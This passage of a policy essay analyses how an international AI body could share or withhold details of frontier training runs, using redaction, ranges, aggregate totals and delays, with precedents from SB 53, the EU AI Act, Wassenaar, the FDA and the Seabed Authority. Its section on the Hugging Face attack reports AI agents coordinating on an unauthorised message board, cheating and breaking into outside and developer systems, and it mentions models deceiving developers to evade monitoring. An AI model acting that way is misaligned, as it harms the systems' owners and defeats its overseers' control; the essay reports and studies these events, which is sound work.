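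The drawback is that the council could no longer find out whether a particular training run was safe. It would know that a regulator had the legal power to refuse Run A and enough staff to examine it, but not what the examination found or whether the regulator approved the model because a minister wanted the country to stay ahead. The design's biggest weakness is that a regulator may be too lenient with its own national champion, because the home state shares in the developer's success.

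Aviation has less of this problem because everyone can see a plane crash. When a Russian charter flight crashed in the Sinai desert in 2015, the United Kingdom stopped flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh without waiting for an international verdict. If a model briefly escaped its developer's control inside a laboratory, other governments might see nothing.

International auditors could look for lenient regulators by reading a sample of their decisions, but some secrets would then leave the developers' home countries. Certificate decisions can also reveal information about a specific company. If a state with only one leading developer loses its certificate for failing to control large training runs, everyone will know which developer the auditors had in mind.

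It is also hard to imagine the organisation withdrawing a certificate from the United States. Other members would have to stop importing products that relied on American AI, which would hurt many of them as much as it hurt the Americans. The threat is more believable against a small country, where the risk is probably lower.

The design allows international staff to monitor companies directly for states that want this service. This would mainly help developing countries that can't afford a specialised regulator, since they could share inspectors. A state with a leading developer could decline. The international staff might therefore know a lot about small companies in poorer countries but almost nothing about the developers that most worry other states.

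The system would not cover military and intelligence projects under direct state authority, so a government could hide a training run by moving it to the defence ministry.

### Runs that cross borders

A developer could also split a run between countries. Suppose national regulators examine runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer performs 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of a run in each of three countries. The run totals 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but each regulator sees only a part that is below the threshold, so all three states could keep their certificates without anyone examining the run.

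Robert Trager, the lead author of the certification proposal, raised this problem at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024) describes his solution, a reporting system for developers and the companies that rent out computing power. To protect their customers, the computing companies would report only metadata where possible, meaning facts about a computation rather than its content. Some countries might also need exceptions for national security.

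Metadata could include most of what a rival needs to estimate a run's compute, such as the number of chips and the start and end dates. The calculation for Run A used little else. The exceptions are also a problem, because a government would be most tempted to claim one for the runs that other governments most wanted to know about.

### Belfield's agency and the supply of chips

The International AI Agency that Belfield proposes would also monitor national regulators. It differs from the certification proposal mainly in its penalty. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, a state without a certified regulatory system could not import the most advanced chips.

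Belfield thinks states would accept checks in return for chips because the largest training runs require those chips and few companies can make them. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three firms. The plan assumes that more compute will keep producing better models, and Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if that stopped being true.

A rival's government would learn whether the home state had a certificate, but the auditors would learn more. Belfield wants the auditors of the largest data centres to receive detailed, anonymised usage reports. One method would tell them only whether a chip was in use, not what it was computing. Even so, an auditor who checked 1,000 random chips every day could probably see when a large run started and ended. For Run A, this would reveal that the run lasted 90 days, which a rival could use to estimate its compute. The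 daily results would therefore need more protection than a simple record of chip use might seem to require.

The auditors would be national at first, though Belfield proposes that the international agency try its own audits and inspections in a later phase. If the agency passed the daily results to its council, a rival's government would have them too.

China might regard the arrangement as American export control, presented more politely. Belfield builds the chips treaty on the existing controls, expects the agency to grow out of cooperation between allies, and separately proposes that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs together. Agreements with adversaries come in the last phase of that joint project. China would be asked to trust a certificate issued to its main competitor by an agency that the competitor's allies had started. China's chip industry is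 also growing, so the offer of imported chips may become less persuasive.

### What the United States and China have agreed to share

The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed to much less than any of these designs would require. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their September announcements, in which each promised talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House used Donald Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese government used "AI".

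Neither announcement defined "incident". The Greek technology site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that what information each side would give the other was also unclear. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either side would be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He also mentioned the planned exchange of testing practices, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still under development.

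Earlier talks help explain the modest aims. At a meeting in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that China naturally saw American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. Later that year, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which didn't require either to describe its models. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) credits alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model with reviving the idea of an emergency channel.

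In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggested that one government would likely warn the other if an AI agent, a system that acts on its own, gained unauthorised access to websites in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own developers report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

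A warning about an attack on Chinese websites would reveal to China that an American developer had a model capable of breaking into them and had lost control of it. China might learn some of this anyway from its own computers. But Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution also lists unexpected behaviour during AI research as a possible incident, and if that happened inside a laboratory, the other government might know nothing about it until it received the warning. Such a warning could reveal an unannounced model and a fault in its safeguards, so a government would have a strong reason to withhold it, and nothing in the announced terms would prevent that.

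Exchanging testing practices reveals less, because neither side has to disclose its results. But it would make any later leak of results more useful. If Chinese testers knew exactly how American testers measured a model's hacking ability, they could give a Chinese model the same test and compare its score with the leaked one.

Scher and colleagues sketch a possible next step, which they call hypothetical and don't recommend as such. Each year, the United States and China would confidentially tell each other the purpose, capabilities and hardware of their most important AI systems. They would also disclose the locations and capacities of their data centres and give notice of large training runs, but would not share their models or algorithms. For Run A, the rival's government would learn of the run's existence, its site and the model's capabilities, but wouldn't be told the methods.

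The table shows who would receive what under each design. The council in the MIRI draft can also invite other states to its discussions and show them sensitive information, so some of those states might receive more than a summary.

| Design | International staff | A rival's government | Other member states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, full agreement | Code, data, compute estimate and, on request, the model | Everything the staff receive except access to the model, if the rival is the United States or China | Perhaps a summary of test results |
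| *Article XIII* of the book's draft treaty | Test results | Perhaps a summary, or details if the Director-General releases them | The same |
| Trager and colleagues, certification | Evidence about regulators, and company information only where a state asks for monitoring | Whether the home state has a certificate | The same |
| Trager's reporting system, described by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Metadata, with possible exceptions for national security | Not specified | Not specified |
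| Belfield, International AI Agency | Evidence about regulators, and later its own audits of data centres | Whether the home state has a certificate | The same |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | None involved | Warnings of serious incidents and good practice in testing | Nothing under the announced terms |

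## Redaction, ranges, totals and delay

Even when the government of a developer's rival is entitled to findings, the secretariat can choose how much detail they contain. It can delete passages, give ranges instead of exact figures, combine several developers' figures into a total, or delay publication. Companies and governments already do all four, and readers have found ways around most of these methods.

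### Deleting passages

Redaction works best for a fact that appears in only one place. The secretariat could delete the line on methods from the report on Run A, but a rival could still infer from the compute and the test scores that the developer had a better method.

Two American states give developers a right to redact. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish a report with each new model, and the largest developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. A developer may redact information when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those reasons allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

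New York's RAISE Act allows redactions on the same grounds and also requires developers to explain them where possible, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The governor signed the final amendment in March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

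The developer publishes these documents itself, so readers can always identify it, and redaction protects only the details. In California, the developer also decides what to remove, and SB 53 doesn't require an official to approve the deletions first. A company could redact an embarrassing test result by calling it a trade secret. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk should discourage this, and the five-year rule gives investigators something to check.

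### What OpenAI withheld about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend six days at its offices. Their joint report of 26 August, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board OpenAI had never authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

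The investigators saw more than a thousand unredacted records of what the agents did and thought. OpenAI withheld several things from the public version, citing intellectual property each time:

- all but thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning (the private version had over a hundred, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others)
- some figures, apparently about the length of the records
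- part of the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the cheating
- some background on how OpenAI had trained and used the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents

Under the agreement, the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, and OpenAI could remove anything else that wasn't already public. OpenAI also set the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned repairs were adequate.

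These limits were probably worse for readers than the deletions. A reader can see that a passage is missing and ask about it, but may never think of a question that the investigators had agreed not to ask. Wijk and colleagues reduced this problem by listing the excluded subjects.

They also stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has a similar statement. A secretariat could easily include one in its own reports, so that governors would know whether the redactions affected the conclusions without seeing what was redacted.

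However, they would have to trust the person making the statement. Wijk and colleagues admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* blamed OpenAI for its "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. An international secretariat with a treaty right to inspect would have less reason to worry about whether companies would invite it again.

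Some redactions also revealed information. The investigators replaced the hidden part of the coordinating agent's name with "[big]". In a summary published the next day, Greenblatt (2026) mentioned that this agent had a larger budget than the one whose work it took over. A reader could reasonably guess that the hidden part referred to the budget's size, but not what that size was. Rivals could also learn what was unusual about the unreleased model from OpenAI's own label for it, "highly-persistent internal model".

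The deletion of the training background is the hardest of these to judge. A council that wanted to prevent another attack would need to know whether something in the model's training had made it behave this way. A rival would want the same passage so it could copy the method or avoid the fault.

### Ranges

A range can give the council what it needs if its endpoints match the thresholds in the rules. If a treaty required a review above 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in SB 53, governors could learn from "above 10²⁶" that the rule applied to Run A, but not how far the run exceeded the threshold.

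Rivals can narrow a range with outside information, as the calculation from Run A's 90 days showed, or with a second report. Suppose one report puts Run A between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, and a later one with different bands puts it between 3 × 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁷. Both are correct, so the run must be between 3 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷, which narrows the range from tenfold to about threefold. The secretariat can prevent this by choosing the bands once and using them for every developer.

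Even with fixed bands, readers can estimate a developer's total more closely when it moves from one band to the next. Suppose the secretariat reports a band for all the compute a developer has used since the treaty took effect, and the total is below 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of March and above it at the end of June. If a rival knows that the developer's chips can perform at most 10²⁵ FLOP a month, it can work out that the June total is between 10²⁶ and 1.3 × 10²⁶, whereas the band alone would have allowed anything up to 10²⁷.

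Statistical offices sometimes add random errors to their figures instead. A secretariat that did this would have to use the same error every time it reported the same run. If it added a new error each time, a reader could average four reports and halve the typical error. Governors might also find it hard to defend refusing a run because of a number the secretariat had deliberately changed.

### When a total is safe

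A total hides individual developers well when there are many of them and none is much larger than the rest. Statistical offices have the same difficulty when they publish the sales of an industry with two or three big companies, since each company can subtract its own sales. One of their standard tests is the p-percent rule. A total *T* is unsafe if

*T* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p* ÷ 100) × *x*₁,

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the largest and second-largest contributions and the office chooses *p*.

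The second-largest company can estimate the largest company's figure more accurately than any other competitor, because it has the most to subtract from the total. Subtracting its own figure leaves the largest company's figure plus those of the smaller companies. If the smaller companies' figures add up to less than *p*% of the largest, this remainder is within *p*% of the largest company's figure.

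Here are two totals for compute, in arbitrary units, with *p* = 15.

| Developers' compute | Total | Left after the two largest | Limit (15% of the largest) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 20, 6, 4 | 100 | 30 | 6 | Safe |
| 60, 35, 5 | 100 | 5 | 9 | Unsafe |

The developer that used 35 units subtracts them from the unsafe total and estimates the leader's use at 65, which is 8% above the real figure of 60. With the safe total, the developer that used 30 units gets an estimate of 70, which is 75% above the leader's real figure of 40.

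sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of a statistical handbook, describes the usual remedy, which is to leave unsafe figures out of the table. If the table also gives a grand total, the office has to leave out a second figure as well, or readers could recover the first by subtraction. A missing figure can still be informative. If the secretariat always published safe totals and one year published none, readers would suspect that one or two developers had pulled ahead of the others.

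The p-percent rule also assumes that readers know nothing about the smaller developers. A stricter version, the pq rule, allows for readers who can already estimate each developer's compute to within *q*%. The second-largest developer is then unsure only about *q*% of the amount left after the two largest, so the secretariat compares that smaller number with the limit. For the first total in the table:

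- if readers can estimate to within 25%, the number is 0.25 × 30 = 7.5, which is above the limit of 6, so the total is safe
- if they can estimate to within 18%, it is 0.18 × 30 = 5.4, so the total is unsafe

The earlier estimate of Run A's compute, based on its duration and a chip count, was accurate to within about 25% if utilisation was the only uncertainty. Slightly better intelligence could therefore make a total unsafe to release after the secretariat had promised to publish it every year.

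### When the readers are governments

Both versions of the rule treat the reader as a single company that knows its own figure, but a home state may know the figures of every developer it regulates. Suppose one state hosts the developers that used 40, 30 and 20 units. It can subtract their combined 90 units from the published total of 100 and learn that developers elsewhere used 10. If a rival state hosts the other two developers, the first state now knows the rival's national total, though not how the 10 units divide between the two. If the rival had only one developer, the first state would know that developer's exact figure.

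The secretariat could correct for this by treating each home state as one contributor. The contributions in the example are then 90 and 10, which leaves nothing after the two largest, so the total fails the test. With only two home states, any total would fail, because each state could subtract its own contribution to find the other's. A council of the United States and China, as in the MIRI draft, therefore couldn't hide anything from either member by adding their developers' figures together.

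A third home state helps only if it keeps its figures private. If three states used 50, 30 and 20 units, 20 would be left after subtracting the two largest, above the minimum of 7.5, so the total would pass. But if the second and third were allies and shared their figures, they could subtract them from the total and find that the first had used exactly 50.

Regular totals cause another problem because readers can subtract one report from the next, as they can with the IAEA's lists for 2018 and 2019. For example, if the secretariat publishes a running total for the year every quarter, readers can work out the figure for each quarter.

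| | Developers' compute since January | Total | Left after the two largest | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of March | 40, 30, 20, 6, 4 | 100 | 30 | 6 |
| End of June | 65, 30, 20, 9, 4 | 128 | 33 | 9.75 |

Both totals pass the test easily, but the difference between them fails it. Only two developers trained anything in the second quarter, and they used 25 and 3 units. The developer that used 3 subtracts them from the increase of 28 and learns that its competitors used exactly 25. If satellite images show that only one large site was busy that spring, it also knows which competitor used them. To prevent this, the secretariat would have to apply the test to every change as well as every total, or publish only once a year.

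Even a safe total would be of limited use to a council. It could show that compute was growing faster than governments had expected, but governors could not use it to decide whether Run A should go ahead.

### Incident reports without names

California's AI law SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, according to the section reproduced by Counsel Stack. The report must not compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. The state's register of official reports lists the first report as due on 1 January 2027, in the entry *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

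The law doesn't set a minimum number of incidents or developers that a total must cover, and readers could probably identify the developer in many cases. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Journalists would probably name the company behind such an incident long before the yearly report came out.

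The fourth kind of incident is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Outsiders might never hear of such an incident, so leaving out the developer's name could protect it. But the law covers only a handful of companies. If the report counted two of these incidents, a developer that had reported one would know that the other had happened at a competitor.

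Officials can also see much more than the yearly report. The Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may send individual incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. Before sending a report, they must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets, but the section doesn't require them to remove the developer's name. The public can't obtain these reports through California's public records law. The anonymity protects a developer mainly from the public and its competitors, while governments, which would also make up an AI council, can have the details.

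### Unnamed models in Britain

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the British government published in December 2025, combined results from two years of tests on more than 30 models. The institute, which is part of that government, wanted to show general trends rather than compare particular models or developers, so most of the report's charts show only the best result so far.

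Readers can still make good guesses. One chart compares the safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed about ten minutes to get past the first system's protections against biological misuse, but over seven hours for the second, which the institute called "Model B". Release dates are public, and few pairs of leading systems came out six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Just before the comparison, the institute mentioned safeguards developed by OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of recent progress. Most readers would start with those two companies, though the mention doesn't prove that either made Model B.

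A line showing the best result so far has a similar weakness. It rises only when a new model beats all earlier ones, so if the chart orders models by release date, a reader can look up which models came out when the line rose.

Naming the developers would have done them little harm, since customers and rivals could mostly test the same models themselves. The AI Security Institute doesn't always leave out names. By May 2026, it had published a separate evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of its simulated cyber-attacks. Anonymity would matter more for an unannounced model like the one in Run A.

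The institute had previously shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the institute's findings also inform work with national security partners and "international counterparts". As in California, the public version doesn't show how much other governments know.

### Secret filings in Europe

The European Union relies on secrecy instead of anonymity. Its AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, the office can ask them for technical documentation that includes a model's training compute and training time, two of the most revealing lines in the report on Run A.

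Article 78 of the Act requires everyone who applies it, including the European Commission and national authorities, to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. If they comply, outsiders never see the filings and so can't connect them to developers. But Article 78 also allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information, where necessary, with regulators in non-EU countries that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. A developer's figures could therefore lawfully reach a government outside the EU.

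The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so readers can usually infer that a listed model passed that figure, although the Commission can also add models trained with less compute. A rival would learn very little from this about a leading model in 2026, when the chips that trained Astra could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about a day.

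### How long to wait

If the secretariat waits long enough, it can publish a full report without helping rivals much. How long it must wait depends on how quickly they catch up. The Trends Report cited outside data that put the gap between closed models and open ones, which anyone can download, at four to eight months. In later cyber tests, the AI Security Institute found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

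Suppose the council receives Run A's test results in June and customers get the model in August. If open models catch up at the pace measured in the later tests, they would match it between December and March. A report published that March, nine months after the council received the results, would reveal little about the model's hacking ability that a rival couldn't learn by downloading and testing an open model.

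Other parts of the report would need a different delay. These are rough judgements for Run A.

| Finding | When it becomes mostly harmless | When the council needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence and planned release | At launch, about two months later | Before it votes |
| Capability results | After about six to nine months | Before it votes |
| Methods | When rivals discover or publish the same idea, which nobody can predict | Before it votes, if the method affects safety |
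| A failed safeguard | When the developer has repaired it | As soon as possible |
| Site | Perhaps not for years, while the data centre is in use | Before an inspection |

The council needs almost all of the information before it becomes harmless to share. The main exception is information about a failed safeguard, which a developer might repair within days. The council could then receive a full description with very little delay, as long as other companies didn't have the same fault.

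Old capability results can also mislead governors. The Trends Report estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, the task lengths in a nine-month-old report would be less than half what the newest models could handle. The institute called eight months an upper bound on the doubling time, so the results may go out of date faster.

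SB 53 handles urgency by informing officials sooner than the public. A developer must report a critical safety incident to officials within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public gets an anonymized report only once a year, so an incident in early January 2027 might not appear until January 2028. The Hugging Face investigation's findings became public much faster, 44 days after the last day it covered.

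A council can't use two schedules in quite the same way, because the rival's government is a member. If governors receive the full report in June and the public receives it the following March, the developer is protected from journalists and smaller competitors but not from the state it fears most. The delay has to apply to governors too. They would vote in June on a short conclusion and see the evidence in March, when they could judge whether the secretariat had advised them well. If it hadn't, they could demand stricter reviews in future, but customers would have been using the model since August.

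## Reporting an approval, a refusal or a condition

If governors vote in June on a short conclusion, rivals can still learn from it, and how much they learn depends mainly on the outcome.

An approval usually reveals the least, because most developers would get one. It confirms that a model exists and meets the rules. Reviewers reveal more when they explain why they were satisfied. The International Seabed Authority, a treaty body that licenses companies to explore for minerals on the international seabed, did this for a Chinese company's test of mining equipment. Its *Report of the Chair of the Legal and Technical Commission* (2025) describes 100.5 hours of collecting within a quarter of a square kilometre, which would gather up to 7,500 tons of metal-rich nodules. The reviewers needed such figures to judge the harm to the seabed, but a competitor could also use them to see how far the company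 had developed its equipment.

Rivals can also use the length of a review to estimate whether a case is hard. Suppose one case in ten is hard, and the secretariat finishes 80% of the easy reviews within 30 days but only 20% of the hard ones. Out of 100 reviews, 18 easy ones and 8 hard ones are still open on day 31. A rival that hears on that day that Run A's developer is still waiting should raise its estimate of the chance that the case is hard from 10% to 31%, or 8 out of 26.

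A condition can show which risks worried the reviewers and which didn't. If the only condition concerns hacking, a rival can infer that the model probably did nothing alarming in the biology tests.

A refusal suggests that the model crossed a limit or came close to one, or that the training method alarmed the reviewers. If the council gives no reason, readers also can't rule out that the developer sent in incomplete papers. This uncertainty helps protect a developer with a remarkable model, but it is unfair to one that merely missed a form, because customers and investors may assume the worst.

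If the secretariat stops a run partway, the date can also help a rival estimate how much training the model had received when something worrying appeared. Suppose the secretariat had monitored Run A during training and ordered a pause on day 60. A rival that knew about the site's 100,000 chips could repeat the earlier multiplication for 60 days and get about 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A cautious rival could watch for the same problem at that point in its own run, while a less cautious one would know how much compute it needed to get there.

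A developer that expects a refusal may withdraw its application first, so rivals will suspect that any withdrawal was made for this reason, even when the real reason is money. In a milder case in 2026, Impossible Metals Bahrain asked the International Seabed Authority for some months to sort out changes to its application. The Authority's *Report of the Chair of the Legal and Technical Commission* (2026) listed the subjects of the company's letter, including a transfer of shares, fundraising and an operating partner. Readers could see that the company hadn't simply failed the review, but they also learned about its business troubles.

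An AI body could instead report that it had closed a case at the developer's request. It would still have to count these cases. If it published refusals but not withdrawals, developers that expected a refusal would withdraw, and the number of refusals would stay close to zero.

### What other regulators disclose about refusals

The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement coordinate their controls on exports of arms and of goods with both civilian and military uses. They tell one another about export licences they have refused. For the more sensitive civilian goods, the group's founding document suggests including much more information in a notice of a refusal than in a notice of an approval.

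| Field | Licence granted | Licence refused |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting country | Yes | Yes |
| Item number and short description | Yes | Yes |
| Number of units | Yes | Yes |
| Recipient | Country only | Names of the recipients, with the end-user's address and country |
| Stated use | No | Yes |
| Reason for refusal | Not applicable | Yes |

Members can get the details of approved sales from exporters. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 743* requires companies to report certain exports twice a year. According to an older page by the bureau's predecessor, the Bureau of Export Administration, exporters had to report the item's control number, the number of units and the destination country. For computers, they also had to state a measure of processing performance, so even the shorter kind of report could include something like compute.

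The longer notice makes sense because a buyer who fails in one country may try another. Members don't have to follow another member's refusal, but a member that approves essentially the same sale within three years should notify the others. The suggested fields include the buyer but not the company that wanted to sell. Members are supposed to keep the notices confidential, but a government that learns who the buyer is and what it wants could still help its own exporters win the order.

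An AI council would have a similar reason to say more about refusals. If it refused Run A, the developer might move the model to a country with a friendlier government. Other states would need the developer's name and enough of a description to recognise the model, but not the test scores or the training method.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now publishes its refusals. When it won't approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that lists the faults. In July 2025, the agency published more than 200 of these letters, all for products it later approved. In September, it added 89 more, for pending or withdrawn applications, and promised to release new letters soon after sending them. It redacts trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details, so a reader can typically learn that the FDA wanted another trial or found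 a problem at a factory, but not the details of the manufacturing process.

The letters show why a regulator might not want to leave the explanation to the company. In a study published in the BMJ in 2015, FDA staff compared 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 with what the companies had announced:

- the press releases covered 93 of the letters' 687 statements about faults, or 14%
- 32 letters called for a new trial of safety or effectiveness, and 19 companies disclosed this
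- seven letters reported higher death rates among treated patients, and one company mentioned it

Companies are probably more careful now that they know the letter will be published. But if the council kept a refusal secret, the AI developer would be as free as those companies once were to tell investors that it had only been asked for a little more paperwork. Publishing even a one-line reason would make that harder.

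### How the Seabed Authority came to name companies

The Seabed Authority is a closer precedent for an AI body, because a small group of experts reviews companies and a council of states decides. The experts sit on the Legal and Technical Commission, which meets in closed session. Only the Council, which has 36 member states, can fine a company or suspend or end its contract.

Information shared in closed sessions can still reach competitors. Mother Jones' *UN Seabed-Mining Watchdog Doing Business “Behind Closed Doors”* (2022) reported that a fifth of the Commission's members worked for companies or agencies with mining contracts. The equivalent at an AI body would be reviewers on leave from rival developers.

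The Commission reads every contractor's annual report and sends its comments to the contractor, with a copy to the sponsoring state, whose role is roughly that of a home state. The Council doesn't normally see these comments. It gets recommendations on applications, but mostly general trends from the annual reports. In July 2026, for example, it learned that a significant number of contractors had spent much less than planned and that many blamed the lack of rules for commercial mining. Governments can act on a trend like this without knowing which contractors are involved, because they are the ones who have to agree on the rules.

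In November 2022, the Council asked the Commission to start naming contractors that had ignored its concerns or answered them badly. The Commission reported more trends the next summer and said it needed criteria before it could name contractors. It published the criteria in the International Seabed Authority's *Criteria for identifying contractors that have responded insufficiently or incompletely* (2024), where it also warned that no treaty or regulation expressly allowed it to name a company publicly for anything short of non-compliance.

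The procedure takes a year. In July, the Commission goes through a checklist that only its members see, and the Authority's Secretary-General sends the Commission's concerns to the contractors. In March, the Commission judges whether the replies were timely, complete and effective, and warns any contractor it still finds unsatisfactory. The following July, the Council may see that contractor's name and specific faults.

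In July 2025, almost three years after the Council had asked for names, the Commission named four contractors, counting UK Seabed Resources twice because it held two contracts. The Commission had sought further explanations from eight contractors and held informal online meetings with five of them. UK Seabed Resources' parent company was bankrupt, and Marawa Research and Exploration had lost its business partner. The Commission was unhappy with how the Cook Islands Investment Corporation had carried out its plan of work, which the company wanted to change. UK Seabed Resources and Marawa had already shared their explanations with member states or the public, so the Commission revealed little that was secret.

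Four days later, the Secretary-General issued a notice, the International Seabed Authority's *Status of contracts for exploration and related matters* (2025). It listed the same names but gave no reasons, and referred readers to the Commission's report. Someone who read only the notice could not have known whether these companies had polluted the ocean or run out of money, so a short notice without reasons can harm a company more than a longer one that includes them.

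For most contractors, the threat of being named was enough. In July 2025, the Commission picked out nine more without naming them to the Council. By July 2026, it was satisfied with eight and had no need to name them. Lawsuits had stopped it from reviewing the ninth.

### Two "unnamed" contractors

Those lawsuits came out of a separate inquiry. In April 2025, The Metals Company (TMC), a Canadian mining firm, applied for American permission to mine outside the Authority's system. The Council responded in July by telling the Commission to "pay specific attention" to contractors that might be breaking their obligations. The Council didn't name TMC, but *Deep sea mining firm TMC gets veiled warning from global body* (Bottollier-Depois, 2025) called the wording a clear reference to the company.

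The Secretary-General first asked all 21 contractors the same questions, which avoided accusing any one of them. All 21 replied that nothing had put them at risk of non-compliance. The Commission then singled out two of them. The International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Legal and Technical Commission* (2026), dated 6 March, does not name the two, but a footnote links to an American licence application by TMC USA, a subsidiary of TMC.

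Two other TMC subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining, took the Authority to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in June. The Authority argued that the footnote hadn't identified NORI because it was in a passage about sponsoring states, not contractors. That is a weak defence, since readers also read the surrounding passages. In a report on 10 July, the Commission still referred to "two unnamed contractors", even though the same report mentioned the court proceedings and the companies' names were by then in the titles of their cases.

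NORI told the Tribunal that it was concerned less about being named than about the Commission identifying it as possibly non-compliant without first explaining the case against it or hearing its reply. The Secretary-General's letter to NORI was dated 16 March, ten days after the report. The Authority answered that it had only asked for information, in a private letter, and that the Commission can only advise. The Council had also stated on 19 March that such identification was "a preliminary step" and not a finding.

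In the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Case concerning an inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), the judges found it plausible that NORI had a right to know the case against it and respond. They also found a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm to that right, but did not grant NORI's request to suspend the inquiry. According to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Seabed Disputes Chamber delivers its Order* (2026), they unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process and to explain its procedure and questions well enough for NORI to answer meaningfully. The order is provisional, and the judges have yet to decide who is right. Ocean Mining Intel's *ISA Responds to ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Provisional Measures Orders* (2026) reports that the Authority maintains the inquiry remains in effect.

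The Council learned less while the case was pending than it had before. Nauru, Singapore and Tonga asked the Commission about its March report, but on its lawyers' advice, the Commission refused to answer. Nauru sponsors NORI, and Tonga sponsors the other company in the case. An AI council would have the same problem if a developer's home state used its seat to find out what the secretariat knew.

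The Council still had to decide whether to extend NORI's expiring contract. The Commission had recommended an extension under a narrow rule, unrelated to the inquiry, based on whether a contractor has tried in good faith and whether outside causes or poor economic conditions have held it back. The Council agreed to the extension in July, and Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reported that some Council members criticised the decision. Because the rule was narrow, NORI did not lose its contract over an unproven suspicion, but governments also renewed the contract without an answer to the question that worried many of them most.

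### Four notices for Run A

An AI council could receive anything from a full file to a number in a yearly total. The four notices below concern Run A. They assume a Rule 4, under which a model that finds more than half of the 40 planted security flaws must pass a second test before customers can use it.

The first is a full report, which would contain all ten lines of the earlier table.

A summary with ranges would leave out the site, the method and the exact dates:

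> The developer trained a model with between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP in the first half of the year. The model found between 21 and 40 of the planted flaws. Its safeguards are adequate for testing. The body approved the model on the condition that it undergoes a second cyber test before release.

A verdict with the rule applied is shorter still:

> Run A falls under Rule 4. The developer has met the rule's requirements to date and must pass the second test before release.

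In an annual count, Run A would be one of the eleven approvals:

> The secretariat completed 12 reviews this year. It approved 11 models, 3 of them with conditions, and refused 1.

| Notice | What a rival learns | What the council can still decide |
|---|---|---|
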